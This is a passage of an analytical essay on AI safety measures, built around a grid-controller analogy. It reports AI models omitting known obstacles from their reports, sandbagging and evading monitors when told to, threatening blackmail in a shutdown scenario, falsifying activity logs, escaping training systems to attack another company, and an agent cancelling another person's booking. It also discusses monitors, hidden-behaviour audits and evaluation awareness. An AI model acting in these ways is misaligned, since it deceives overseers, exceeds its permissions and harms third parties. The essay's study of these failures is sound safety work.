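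OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. The blogger thezvi, who quotes OpenAI's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. That is plausible, partly because the new model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm it. The tests do show that poor reporting, one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, was still a problem in the model that replaced it seven weeks later. The omissions may be much milder than the earlier deception, and OpenAI says it is investigating them.

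With the release, OpenAI tightened the default limits on risky cybersecurity requests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that this made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cybersecurity work. Researchers call such a drawback a safety tax. The tax can also be money or delay, but lost performance is usually the most important form. A high tax can leave an effective technique providing no protection because nobody adopts it. In Dung and Mai's extreme example, building only AI systems as capable as those of 2010 would prevent any catastrophe, but many developers would refuse to do so because the tax is so high.

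### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Dung and Mai included the safety tax in an analysis of which alignment techniques fail under the same conditions. They judged whether each of seven techniques would have a non-negligible chance of failing in each of seven conditions, reasoning from the research literature without running experiments.

Two of the techniques train a model on feedback, one from people and the other from AI. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.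 In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers then train a stronger system on the combined work.

The conditions are also fairly varied. Developers may be unwilling to accept the safety tax. AI capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. Models may learn deceptive alignment early in training, or collude with the systems meant to check them. Training a model in a narrow bad habit may cause general misbehaviour, known as emergent misalignment, as happened when researchers trained language models to write insecure code. Judging an answer may be no easier than producing one. And good behaviour learned in training may not carry over to new situations.

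| Technique | Unpaid safety tax | Capability jump | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging is hard | Poor carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Holds | May fail | May fail | Holds | May fail | May fail | May fail |
| AI feedback | Holds | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |
| Weak-to-strong training | Holds | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |
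| Debate | Unclear | May fail | Holds | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |
| Representation engineering | Holds | Holds | May fail | Holds | Holds | Holds | May fail |
| Scientist AI | May fail | Unclear | Holds | Unclear | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Iterated amplification | May fail | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | May fail |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, the three techniques that are easiest to add to today's models, may all fail in the same five conditions. On this analysis, a developer who already uses human feedback gains no protection in those conditions by adding the other two. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the fact that all three adjust the same kind of model in much the same way and depend on someone being able to judge its answers.

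Representation engineering would help that developer much more, leaving only early deception and poor carry-over. Adding debate would leave only poor carry-over. But debate is more speculative, because Dung and Mai know of no leading AI model trained with it, and it may not fit how developers now train their models.

Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and several problems support that description. They describe iterated amplification as vulnerable to deception and collusion in the text, but list it as robust to them in the table. The favourable row for representation engineering assumes that a model's important tendencies correspond to stable internal patterns, which they concede elsewhere may be false. The table also treats a small chance of failure the same as a near certainty, and it does not estimate how likely any of the seven conditions is. Someone who thinks early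 deception is by far the most probable condition should focus mostly on that column, where representation engineering does no better than the cheap techniques.

The similarity of the three cheap techniques follows from how they work, so it seems more reliable than any individual cell in the table. I would not put much weight on the exact number of gaps in each row.

### Which technique deserves the next grant?

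A small example illustrates Dung and Mai's preference for techniques that fail under different conditions. Suppose developers already use a technique that fails in 10% of the situations that matter, and they can add either technique B or technique C. B fails in only 5% of situations, but four-fifths of its failures coincide with those of the existing technique, so both fail in 4%. C fails in 20%, but independently of the existing technique, so both fail in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. Adding C therefore leaves half as much risk as adding B, even though C alone fails four times as often.

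The safety tax can reverse this choice. Suppose developers would certainly adopt B, which is cheap, but would adopt C only with probability *u*, because it makes their models less capable. Funding C then leaves an expected failure rate of

2% × *u* + 10% × (1 − *u*).

C improves on the 4% that B offers only if more than 75% of developers adopt it. A funder who expects half of them to adopt C would do better to choose B, or to spend the money on making C cheaper to use. Regulation that makes developers bear the extra cost of C would raise adoption directly, which is one reason Dung and Mai want political action alongside technical work.

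The value of an investment in alignment research also depends on who makes it. Human feedback makes models more helpful and less likely to insult customers, so companies already have a commercial reason to fund it, and a charity's contribution would probably replace money they would have spent anyway. Dung and Mai suggest that the leading companies are well placed to study debate because they have the models and equipment. Dung and Mai see more of a role for public money in Scientist AI, because a company racing its competitors is unlikely to accept its safety tax.

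These calculations assume that we know how much the techniques' failures overlap, but nobody has measured this. Researchers could get some evidence fairly easily with Chen and colleagues' set-up by training one copy of a small model with each technique, running all the copies through the same tests, and counting how often they fail the same ones. This would be roughly the alignment equivalent of Knight and Leveson's experiment on separately written software, though it would miss any failure that the tests cannot provoke.

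### What alignment does about a stuck sensor

Even if alignment research succeeded completely and the controller pursued exactly the power company's goals, the stuck sensor would still cause the blackout, because the controller would be acting on wrong information. A second sensor would do more to prevent this failure than any amount of alignment research.

Alignment could help a little if the controller is capable enough to notice a faulty reading. The power flowing into a substation has to match the power flowing out, apart from small losses, so a frozen reading on one line will sooner or later disagree with the readings on neighbouring lines. A controller trained to admit uncertainty might report the discrepancy and hold off acting. Chen and colleagues' agents reduced ten failures, including confidently concealing uncertainty, but they did so in a small language model answering questions,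 which is a very different task from controlling a power grid.

The company could test for this by freezing one sensor in the simulator and checking whether the controller mentions it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a similar test, "Broken Search Tool", among its checks for deceptive behaviour towards users. The company should not pay for alignment research to get this benefit, because a short program that adds up the flows at each substation could raise the same alarm for far less money.

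But if the company already has a capable controller, honest reporting still matters when the equipment fails. The controller may notice the frozen reading and leave it out of its report, as GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes leaves out the obstacles it meets. The engineers would then miss a warning that the existing controller could have given them.

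## What do interpretability and capability evaluations tell a decision-maker?

Interpretability and capability evaluations provide information about the grid controller but don't change it. An interpretability team might find that the controller keeps track of overloads it leaves out of its reports. A capability evaluation might show that it can write a false report that would fool an engineer. Neither finding prevents a blackout unless someone retrains the controller, restricts it or decides not to switch it on. A company that would run the controller whatever the results should spend the money on a relay instead.

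The value of information from interpretability and capability evaluations depends on how often they detect a problem that exists and whether anyone will change course in response.

### Looking for a concept inside a network

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which change at each of the model's layers. Nobody chose what the numbers mean. To find a concept, researchers usually look for a pattern across the whole list that becomes stronger when the model is dealing with that concept.

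One way to find a pattern in a model's activations is to compare pairs of texts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a medical chatbot that drops its advice as soon as a patient objects. Researchers write pairs of statements in which the chatbot either stands by an honest assessment or gives in to please the user. They feed both statements to the model, record the activations at the end of each, and average the differences across pairs. If they add the resulting pattern to the activations while the model talks to patients, the model should stick to its advice more often. Patterns found this way often work less well on tasks that differ somewhat from the original examples.

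A pattern inside a model can accompany a concept without influencing the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To rule it out, researchers have to alter the pattern and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic ran this test in July using a new technique, the Jacobian lens.

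For each layer, Anthropic's researchers calculated how a small change in the activations affects the words the model later produces, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. This gave them a pattern for every word in the model's vocabulary. They can then compare the model's current activations with these patterns to rank the words those activations tend to make more likely, including some that never appear in the output. When Claude was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

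The researchers then swapped "spider" for "ant". If *s* is the pattern for "spider" and *t* the pattern for "ant", they can write the activations as

*a* × *s* + *b* × *t* + everything else.

Exchanging *a* and *b* makes the strong "spider" pattern weak and the weak "ant" pattern strong, and changes nothing else. Claude then answered 6 instead of 8. Swapping "France" for "China" in the same way changed its answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, so several parts of the network were evidently using the same pattern.

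The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes a more systematic test. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before it answered, they checked which item it had chosen, then reran the prompt with the pattern for a different item swapped in. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They also split a fuller representation of each concept into two parts. The part made up of the lens's patterns accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest.

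That is strong evidence that these patterns control what the model reports about its own thinking. But they account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and the model can speak fluently and recall simple facts without them. The lens mostly covers concepts that fit into a single word or piece of a word, and its output for the first third of the layers is largely noise. It might miss a bad habit that had become as automatic as grammar.

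### A blind audit

In the swap experiments, the researchers knew which concept they were looking for, but an auditor usually doesn't. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an AI investigator finds a problem without being told what it is.

Researchers trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They trained half the versions on example conversations that showed the behaviour and half on invented documents that described it. They then trained all the versions not to admit to the behaviour, using a stricter method for half of each group.

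The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and another AI model judged whether any described the hidden behaviour. The investigator ran 16 times on each model with each tool.

| What the investigator could use besides chat | Runs that identified the behaviour |
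|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri's test conversations | 30.9% |
| Text completion, with a second AI writing varied openings | 58.0% |
| Imitation of the user's next message, with a second AI's help | 53.2% |
| Forced openings to the model's replies, with a second AI's help | 51.6% |
| A pattern added to the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not examine the model's internals. In text completion, for example, the target continues a piece of raw text instead of replying as an assistant, which may reveal information it has learned to withhold from users. The tools' advantage depended on having a second AI write the openings. When the investigator had to write its own, they did no better than ordinary chat.

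Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. On models with the stricter training, tools that had worked on easier targets often made the results worse.

The investigator may be partly at fault. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good clues, but the investigator ignored them, lost them among irrelevant ones or failed to turn them into a hypothesis. A more capable investigator might get more from the same tools. But *Pando* (2026) tested interpretability methods on models trained to follow a known decision tree, and also found that most of the methods failed. Access to the internals helped an agent predict the model's decisions only when the method identified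 the features those decisions depended on.

A tool that performs poorly on average can still be worth having. With chat alone, the investigator spotted models that deferred too readily to users in 17 of 64 runs. With Petri's summaries, it spotted them in 41, although it did worse on several other behaviours. An auditor who uses both methods will miss fewer problems than the averages suggest, because each method catches some problems that the other misses.

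All these behaviours were planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results on planted behaviours can vary significantly with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. The same caution applies to *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), published in November, which reports that lightly retraining a model on a small, fixed set of examples can expose a hidden behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. This would avoid a long search through possible prompts, but nobody has yet properly compared the method with other audits.

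### What it means to find nothing

Suppose a fifth of the models that reach an auditor have a serious hidden behaviour, and the auditor finds it 58% of the time. Suppose also that the auditor can check each guess, so that a harmless model always passes. If *p* is the share of models with the behaviour and *s* is the chance of finding it, a model that passes still has the behaviour with probability

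*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

Here it falls from 20% to 9.5%. An audit by chat alone would lower it only to 13.9%. To lower it to 1%, the auditor would have to find 96% of hidden behaviours.

This calculation makes the audit look more informative than it is, for two reasons. AuditBench contained no harmless models, so we don't know how often the investigator would have wrongly accused one. The 58% is also an average over targets of very different difficulty. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents. Most of the tool's advantage disappeared on models that had learned from conversations and received the stricter training, so a clean audit is least informative about models that conceal things well.

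Interpretability research can also miss a problem if it examines only part of a model. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that reports finding no deception circuit, meaning a set of connected components that together produce deceptive behaviour. If the team examined only 30% of the model's computations, the circuit could be in the other 70%. They want such reports to state what the team examined. For example, a report could say that the team found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of scores for influence on the output.

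Researchers may misunderstand even the part of a model they have examined. Barez and colleagues describe how one team explained how small networks learned a kind of abstract algebra. A second team argued that this explanation was incomplete, and a third showed that both teams' explanations were incomplete. Those networks were tiny compared with a commercial language model.

A positive finding is more useful because somebody can check it. If an audit suggests that the controller omits overloads on lines from the cheapest generators, an engineer can compare one of those lines with the controller's reports the same afternoon. But she needs the finding in a form she can use, and a list of activation patterns would give her nothing to compare with the reports. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) distinguishes access to a model's internals from usable evidence.

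### The cost of too much interpretability

Barez and colleagues warn against spending too much on interpretability, and their warning carries some weight because they believe interpretability can make AI safer. Money and researchers that go into interpretability cannot go into behavioural safeguards or alignment training, which may reduce risk sooner. If those would have done more good, the extra spending on interpretability leaves AI systems less safe than they could have been.

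Their main evidence is the computing time that interpretability work needs on large models. One current method for tracing a model's computations can take thousands of hours of chip time on a model with nine billion parameters, and leading models are far larger. They also criticise the idea that developers should fully understand a model before releasing it, since partial understanding combined with good safeguards may be enough for ordinary uses. They argue that before making a large investment, a funder should estimate how much safety it would add compared with other uses of the same money.

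AuditBench allows a very rough estimate of that kind. The best tool that works from outside the model raised the investigator's success rate by 22.5 percentage points, while tools that work on the internals raised it by 6.7 points on the group of models where they clearly helped. On that evidence, someone who wants to find hidden behaviours in today's models should pay for better ways to question the models. The case for interpretability is stronger where an auditor can learn little from a model's behaviour, as when the model detects that somebody is watching.

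### How a capability threshold works

Interpretability findings rarely come with an agreed response, whereas a capability threshold is supposed to settle the response in advance. The developer names a dangerous ability, tests for it, and commits to certain safeguards if the model has it. In the simulator, engineers could instruct the grid controller to hide an overload from the comparison program. If it succeeded even once in 100 attempts, the company would have to wire the line sensors directly to the control room before connecting the controller to the grid.

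According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

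GPT-6 Astra was the first model to receive that rating. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent ones. While taking that test, the model also found and used two unknown flaws. Experts then tried the model on a hardened web browser, and it produced a file that, when opened, broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

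OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It isolated its internal systems more strictly, encrypted saved copies of the model, and required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. It initially gave only a small group of outside testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. It also trained the model to resist misuse. In tests designed to get round that training, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

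Information clearly led to action here, though the test results were only part of the reason. OpenAI had paused some of the training for two weeks because its agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided for itself that the safeguards were sufficient.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making existing weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy new ones. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, which it released in July, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It later concluded that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 either.

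The two companies' findings need different kinds of evidence. One working attack on a hardened browser is strong evidence that a model can attack hardened browsers. To show that a model can't help design a new weapon, testers have to try hard to get that help, in many ways, and fail. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic's conclusion depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Developers now release new models every few weeks, and tests that need scarce experts are hard to repeat for each one.

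### When a low score misleads

A capability evaluation gives a lower limit on what a model can do. Testers may have given the model poor tools or instructions, and someone else may get it to do more after release.

A model might also deliberately underperform on an evaluation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on evaluations and evade monitoring, the model did so undetected. OpenAI had no evidence that the model does this unprompted, and its high cybersecurity scores suggest that it wasn't underperforming there. But the result weakens any future claim that a model is safe because it failed a capability test. A developer can partly guard against this by training the model on the task to see whether its score jumps, though the training costs extra.

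Once a model gets everything right on a test, the test can't show how much more the model can do. If the hardest task takes a skilled person a day, a model that completes it might also be able to do tasks that take a month, or it might not. ExploitBench has reached this point, and so has the task suite of METR, a research organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete by how long they take people. A threshold set higher than the available tests can measure will never trigger anything, however capable the model is, so anyone who relies on thresholds has to keep paying for harder tests.

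### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Even a perfect capability test doesn't measure whether the model would use the ability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the tendency to do so a propensity.

A model that is better at carrying out attacks can be less inclined to attempt them. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that its agents had been taking when they attacked Hugging Face, and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra, the more capable attacker, never tried. Astra would therefore be rated more dangerous than Sol on capability alone, but much safer on this test alone.

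The two results matter for different safeguards. Astra's capability is a reason to limit access, since a criminal using it supplies the bad intention. The zero describes what the model does by itself, and it is a much weaker basis for a decision. If a model makes no attempt in 100 independent tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3% at the 95% confidence level. The rate may also differ in situations unlike the tests.

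Tendencies are also awkward to measure because they can be too weak or too strong, whereas more capability always helps on a capability test. A grid controller that takes too many risks will overload lines, and one that takes too few will cut off customers unnecessarily. Romero and colleagues therefore describe each test question by the range of a tendency that leads to a good answer. They released questions for 28 tendencies, including risk aversion, need for power and a habit of speaking confidently without knowledge.

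One AI model wrote the questions and another judged the range for each. The two agreed exactly on 30.5% of the questions and came within one step, on a seven-step scale, on 83.2%. These figures only check whether the labels make sense and are not yet evidence about any AI system. Capability testing is more developed than testing for tendencies, so a developer who wants to base a release decision on tendencies has to rely on newer and rougher measures.

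### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened blackmail, but Sonnet 4.5 never did.

The Jacobian lens gave a reason to doubt this improvement. Before the model had written anything, the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the list. When the researchers switched off the patterns linked to recognising a test and ran the scenario again, the model threatened blackmail some of the time. The original clean result was therefore weaker evidence than it looked, which reading the model's answers alone would not have revealed. The experiment doesn't prove that the model would blackmail a real executive, because switching off the patterns may have disturbed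 its judgement in other ways.

Evaluation awareness can grow during training, and in one OpenAI run it rose from 2% to 20.6%. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of tests, it will misbehave in 9.8% of all tests. If it recognises 20.6%, the measured rate falls to 7.9%, which is still close enough for most decisions. If it recognised 90%, the measured rate would be 1%, and a developer would underestimate the problem tenfold.

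A model may recognise tests about blackmail or sabotage much more often than tests of routine tasks, because those scenarios tend to be the most contrived, and an average across all tests may hide this difference. Developers also can't measure recognition just by counting the cases in which a model mentions being tested. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this model mentioned being tested less than its predecessor did, but could often tell a test from real use without mentioning it.

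Tests of ordinary automation mostly avoid this problem, because a relay responds to current the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Knight and Leveson could test their students' programs without wondering whether the programs performed better because they were being tested. They still had to choose realistic inputs, which any tester of ordinary equipment can fail to do.

In the best-known exception, Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the conditions of an official emissions test and to run their pollution controls fully only then. Investigators could eventually find the instructions responsible because somebody had written them. If the grid controller learned in training to report honestly in the simulator but omit overloads in service, investigators would have no such line of code to find.

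The power company can get around this by comparing the share of overloads the controller reports in the simulator with the share it reports in service, using line readings that reach the control room independently of the controller. If the controller reports nearly every overload in the simulator but only half of them on the real grid, the simulator tests can't be trusted, even if no one can explain from the controller's internals how it tells the two apart.

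## Which measures help against both sources, and which trade one risk for the other?

A second sensor helps the power company mainly against a stuck sensor, and honesty training helps mainly against hidden overloads. Shared measures lower both automation fragility and AI-specific risk. One is to let each command from the controller redirect only a small share of the grid's power. Either version of the controller might then black out a district, but blacking out a city would be harder. Other measures lower one risk and raise the other.

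| Measure | Automation fragility | AI-specific risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Helps | Helps | The system can do less damage, whatever goes wrong |
| Isolation | Helps | Helps | Trouble in one part does not reach the next |
| Activity monitoring | Helps | Helps | People can step in early, if there is time |
| Staged deployment | Helps | Helps | The first failures happen where little is at stake |
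| Incident reporting | Helps | Helps | Others can fix the same weakness before it harms them |
| Backups and recovery | Helps | Helps | Damage lasts less long, if anyone can undo it |
| Interlocks and circuit breakers | Helps | Helps if the system cannot get round them | They limit actions, not goals |
| Second sensor | Helps | Neutral | A dishonest controller can leave out two readings as easily as one |
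| Alignment research | Mostly neutral | Helps | It changes the system's goals, not the equipment |
| More capable model | Helps | Harmful if the model is misaligned | It makes fewer mistakes and pursues any goal more effectively |
| Extra AI checkers | Helps somewhat | Uncertain | They may share the faults they are meant to catch |
| Wide access to models | Helps | Harmful if a model is dangerous | Fewer people depend on one model, but nobody can recall it |

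The marks are judgements about how each measure works, and the size of each effect varies a great deal from system to system.

### What shared measures need against a strategic failure

Limiting permissions means giving a system only the access its job requires. Against chance failures, it is often enough to leave dangerous options out of the interface, because a faulty program won't search for them, but a capable agent might. *AI Safety* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The gym's ordinary interface did not let customers cancel each other's bookings, but the software behind it didn't check who was making a request. The agent discovered this and removed the person at the front of the list. To prevent this, the booking software itself has to reject unauthorized cancellations.

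Permissions that are harmless individually can also be dangerous in combination. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which is access that remains active even when nobody needs it. OpenAI's agents had used one shared service to leave each other messages.

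Isolation loosens the tight coupling that Perrow worried about, but isolated parts can't help each other. A grid cut off from its neighbours, for example, cannot import electricity in an emergency. An engineer can guard against chance failures by checking that every unnecessary connection is closed, but guarding against strategic failures requires somebody to try to break out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models that continuously try to reach the internet from inside its research systems, or to contact agents they are supposed to be separated from. This is a much more demanding test than checking connections, though a misaligned model might not report every gap it finds.

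Activity monitoring needs a record that the monitored system cannot change. Lu and Bengio report that OpenAI's agents had worked out how to make an activity log show one command when they had run another, and that about 7% of the agents examined had tried this on a small scale. Lu and Bengio recommend copying a system's actions through a one-way channel to a separate monitor, which reports to people by its own route. The power company's direct connection from the line sensors to the control room is a simple version of this arrangement.

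The response must also be faster than the harm. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and its staff should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI has since built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A cascading blackout can take only seconds, so a grid would still need automatic relays.

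OpenAI tested its new monitors by replaying the records of its July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is good evidence that the monitors would catch the same behaviour again. But recorded agents can't react to a new monitor, and live agents that knew about it might have acted differently.

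Staged deployment gives a system more access or more users one step at a time. This worked in a case described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), where limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, then restored it to a limited extent after adding safeguards. Because a misaligned system may behave well until it has something to gain, each stage needs limits that would hold even if the system changed its behaviour as soon as it reached that stage. The developer also has to be able to return the system to an earlier stage.

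Incident reporting is useful because somebody else is probably running the same equipment or model. In ordinary industries, the main difficulty is getting people to report. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists the usual obstacles: an awkward form, no follow-up, and fear that somebody will use the report against its writer. If the failure may be strategic, reports should also cover attempts that did no harm, because a blocked attempt is a sign that the system is exploiting gaps. OpenAI turned the failures of its long-running model into new tests, and found that improving the model on those tests also made it safer in use. According to its *Safety Systems* page, OpenAI has also published a framework for reporting misalignment, with six initial reports. Lu and Bengio want companies and countries to record such evidence in a common form, since none of them sees enough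 near misses alone.

Backups only help with harm that can be undone. The gym customer told his agent to reverse the cancellation immediately, but the agent could not restore the other person's place. Restoring yesterday's copy of the grid controller repairs a corrupted file, but it doesn't help if the controller is misaligned, because the copy has the same wrong goal. In that case the power company needs something different to fall back on, such as a simple hand-written program stored where the controller can't reach it, and its engineers need regular practice in running the grid that way.

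### The price of a more capable controller

Suppose the company can buy a more capable controller. Ordinary mistakes currently cost it £10 million a year on average, and the new controller would reduce this to £4 million. But misalignment would add an expected £20 million a year to losses with the old controller and £100 million with the new one, because the new one would find better ways to pursue its goal. If both are equally likely to be misaligned, the upgrade reduces total expected losses only if the probability of misalignment is below 6/80, or 7.5%.

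Limited permissions make the choice easier. If they kept the new controller's extra loss to £40 million, the upgrade would be worthwhile at any probability up to 6/20, or 30%. A shared measure can therefore be worth buying partly because it lets the company use better equipment safely.

These figures are invented, but developers face the same conflict. OpenAI says its long-running model's persistence helped the model solve difficult problems but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The conflict is not inevitable, though, because GPT-6 Astra left alone the targets that had drawn the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. The company should estimate the two probabilities separately, if it can, instead of assuming they are equal.

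### Do AI checkers make the same mistakes?

The company might ask several AI models to review the controller's plans, but this redundancy is worth less if they are often wrong together.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A buyer who picks the best model from each of three suppliers may therefore get less variety than she expects.

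Shared errors also distort reviews. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested whether programs written by AI models fail independently, a question Knight and Leveson had studied with student programmers. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and that figure fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. Changing the programming language or the instructions mattered much less than changing the model. The gain is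 now fairly cheap to obtain, but a buyer who had assumed independence would have expected one more than twice as large.

Another way to express the overlap is to ask how many independent opinions a group of models is worth. If every pair of *n* models has the same correlation *ρ*, the answer is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated a correlation (*ρ*) of about 0.52 between five models sorting software packages, which made them equivalent to about 1.6 independent opinions. As the number of models *n* grows, the formula approaches 1/*ρ*, so at that correlation even a thousand models would be equivalent to fewer than two independent opinions.

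Correlations between pairs of checkers may still not show how often all of them fail together. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of dangerous plans, and any two of them both miss 4%. All three might miss the same 4%, or each pair might miss a different 4%, so that no plan gets past all three. If one alarm is enough to stop a plan, 4% of dangerous plans get through in the first case and none in the second.

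Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this joint failure directly. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, about two and a half times the rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models. No vote among the models could have got those problems right. With so few shared failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of the problems may also have had faulty answer keys. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) raises that possibility for questions that four models all got wrong, though it also warns against treating agreement between models as evidence that they are right.

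Models share fewer errors in some kinds of work. *From Outliers to Errors*, a 2026 audit of four models' translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, found 150 passages with at least one major error. In 132 of them, only one model made a major error. But the auditors left more than half of the translations of those passages unjudged, so they may have missed some shared errors.

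A buyer can try to choose checkers that differ. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that having different suppliers is weak evidence that two checkers are independent, because suppliers train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same base model, and test against the same benchmarks. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a cheap way to measure how similar two models are. They compress both models' answers to the same open-ended prompts into a single file, as one would zip a file. If that file is hardly larger than one model's answers compressed alone, the answers share many patterns. They then correct for how often each character occurs.

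The measure was tested on 38 models and ten other sets of questions. Among the pairs of models it rated most different, agreement on wrong answers beyond what chance would produce was 48% lower than among the pairs it rated most similar. Comparing the meanings of the answers instead showed almost no such pattern. The relationship was clear on only four of the ten sets taken separately, and nobody has shown that choosing checkers this way makes a real system safer. The measure would still be a sensible first filter, followed by a count of the misses the checkers share on the company's own plans.

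All these figures come from questions that nobody designed to fool the checkers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that a trick that gets past one learned checker may get past others too, so the checkers' errors could overlap much more in a strategic failure. The power company's short program that compares readings with reports is a better second check. It does no language processing or planning, and it shares few weaknesses with the controller.

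### Wide access or a few guarded models?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. Such policies include requiring a licence to build it and banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If only a few companies have powerful models, many applications will depend on the same one, and attackers can exploit one flaw in all of them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' employees will have the access that some safety research requires. The protection also disappears if somebody leaks the model.

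Narayanan and Kapoor think that early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers would help whatever AI turns out to be. They think open releases, competition between developers and a variety of regulators would help if AI is a normal technology but "might make it harder to control a potential superintelligent AI." They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously for now, while preparing to change course.

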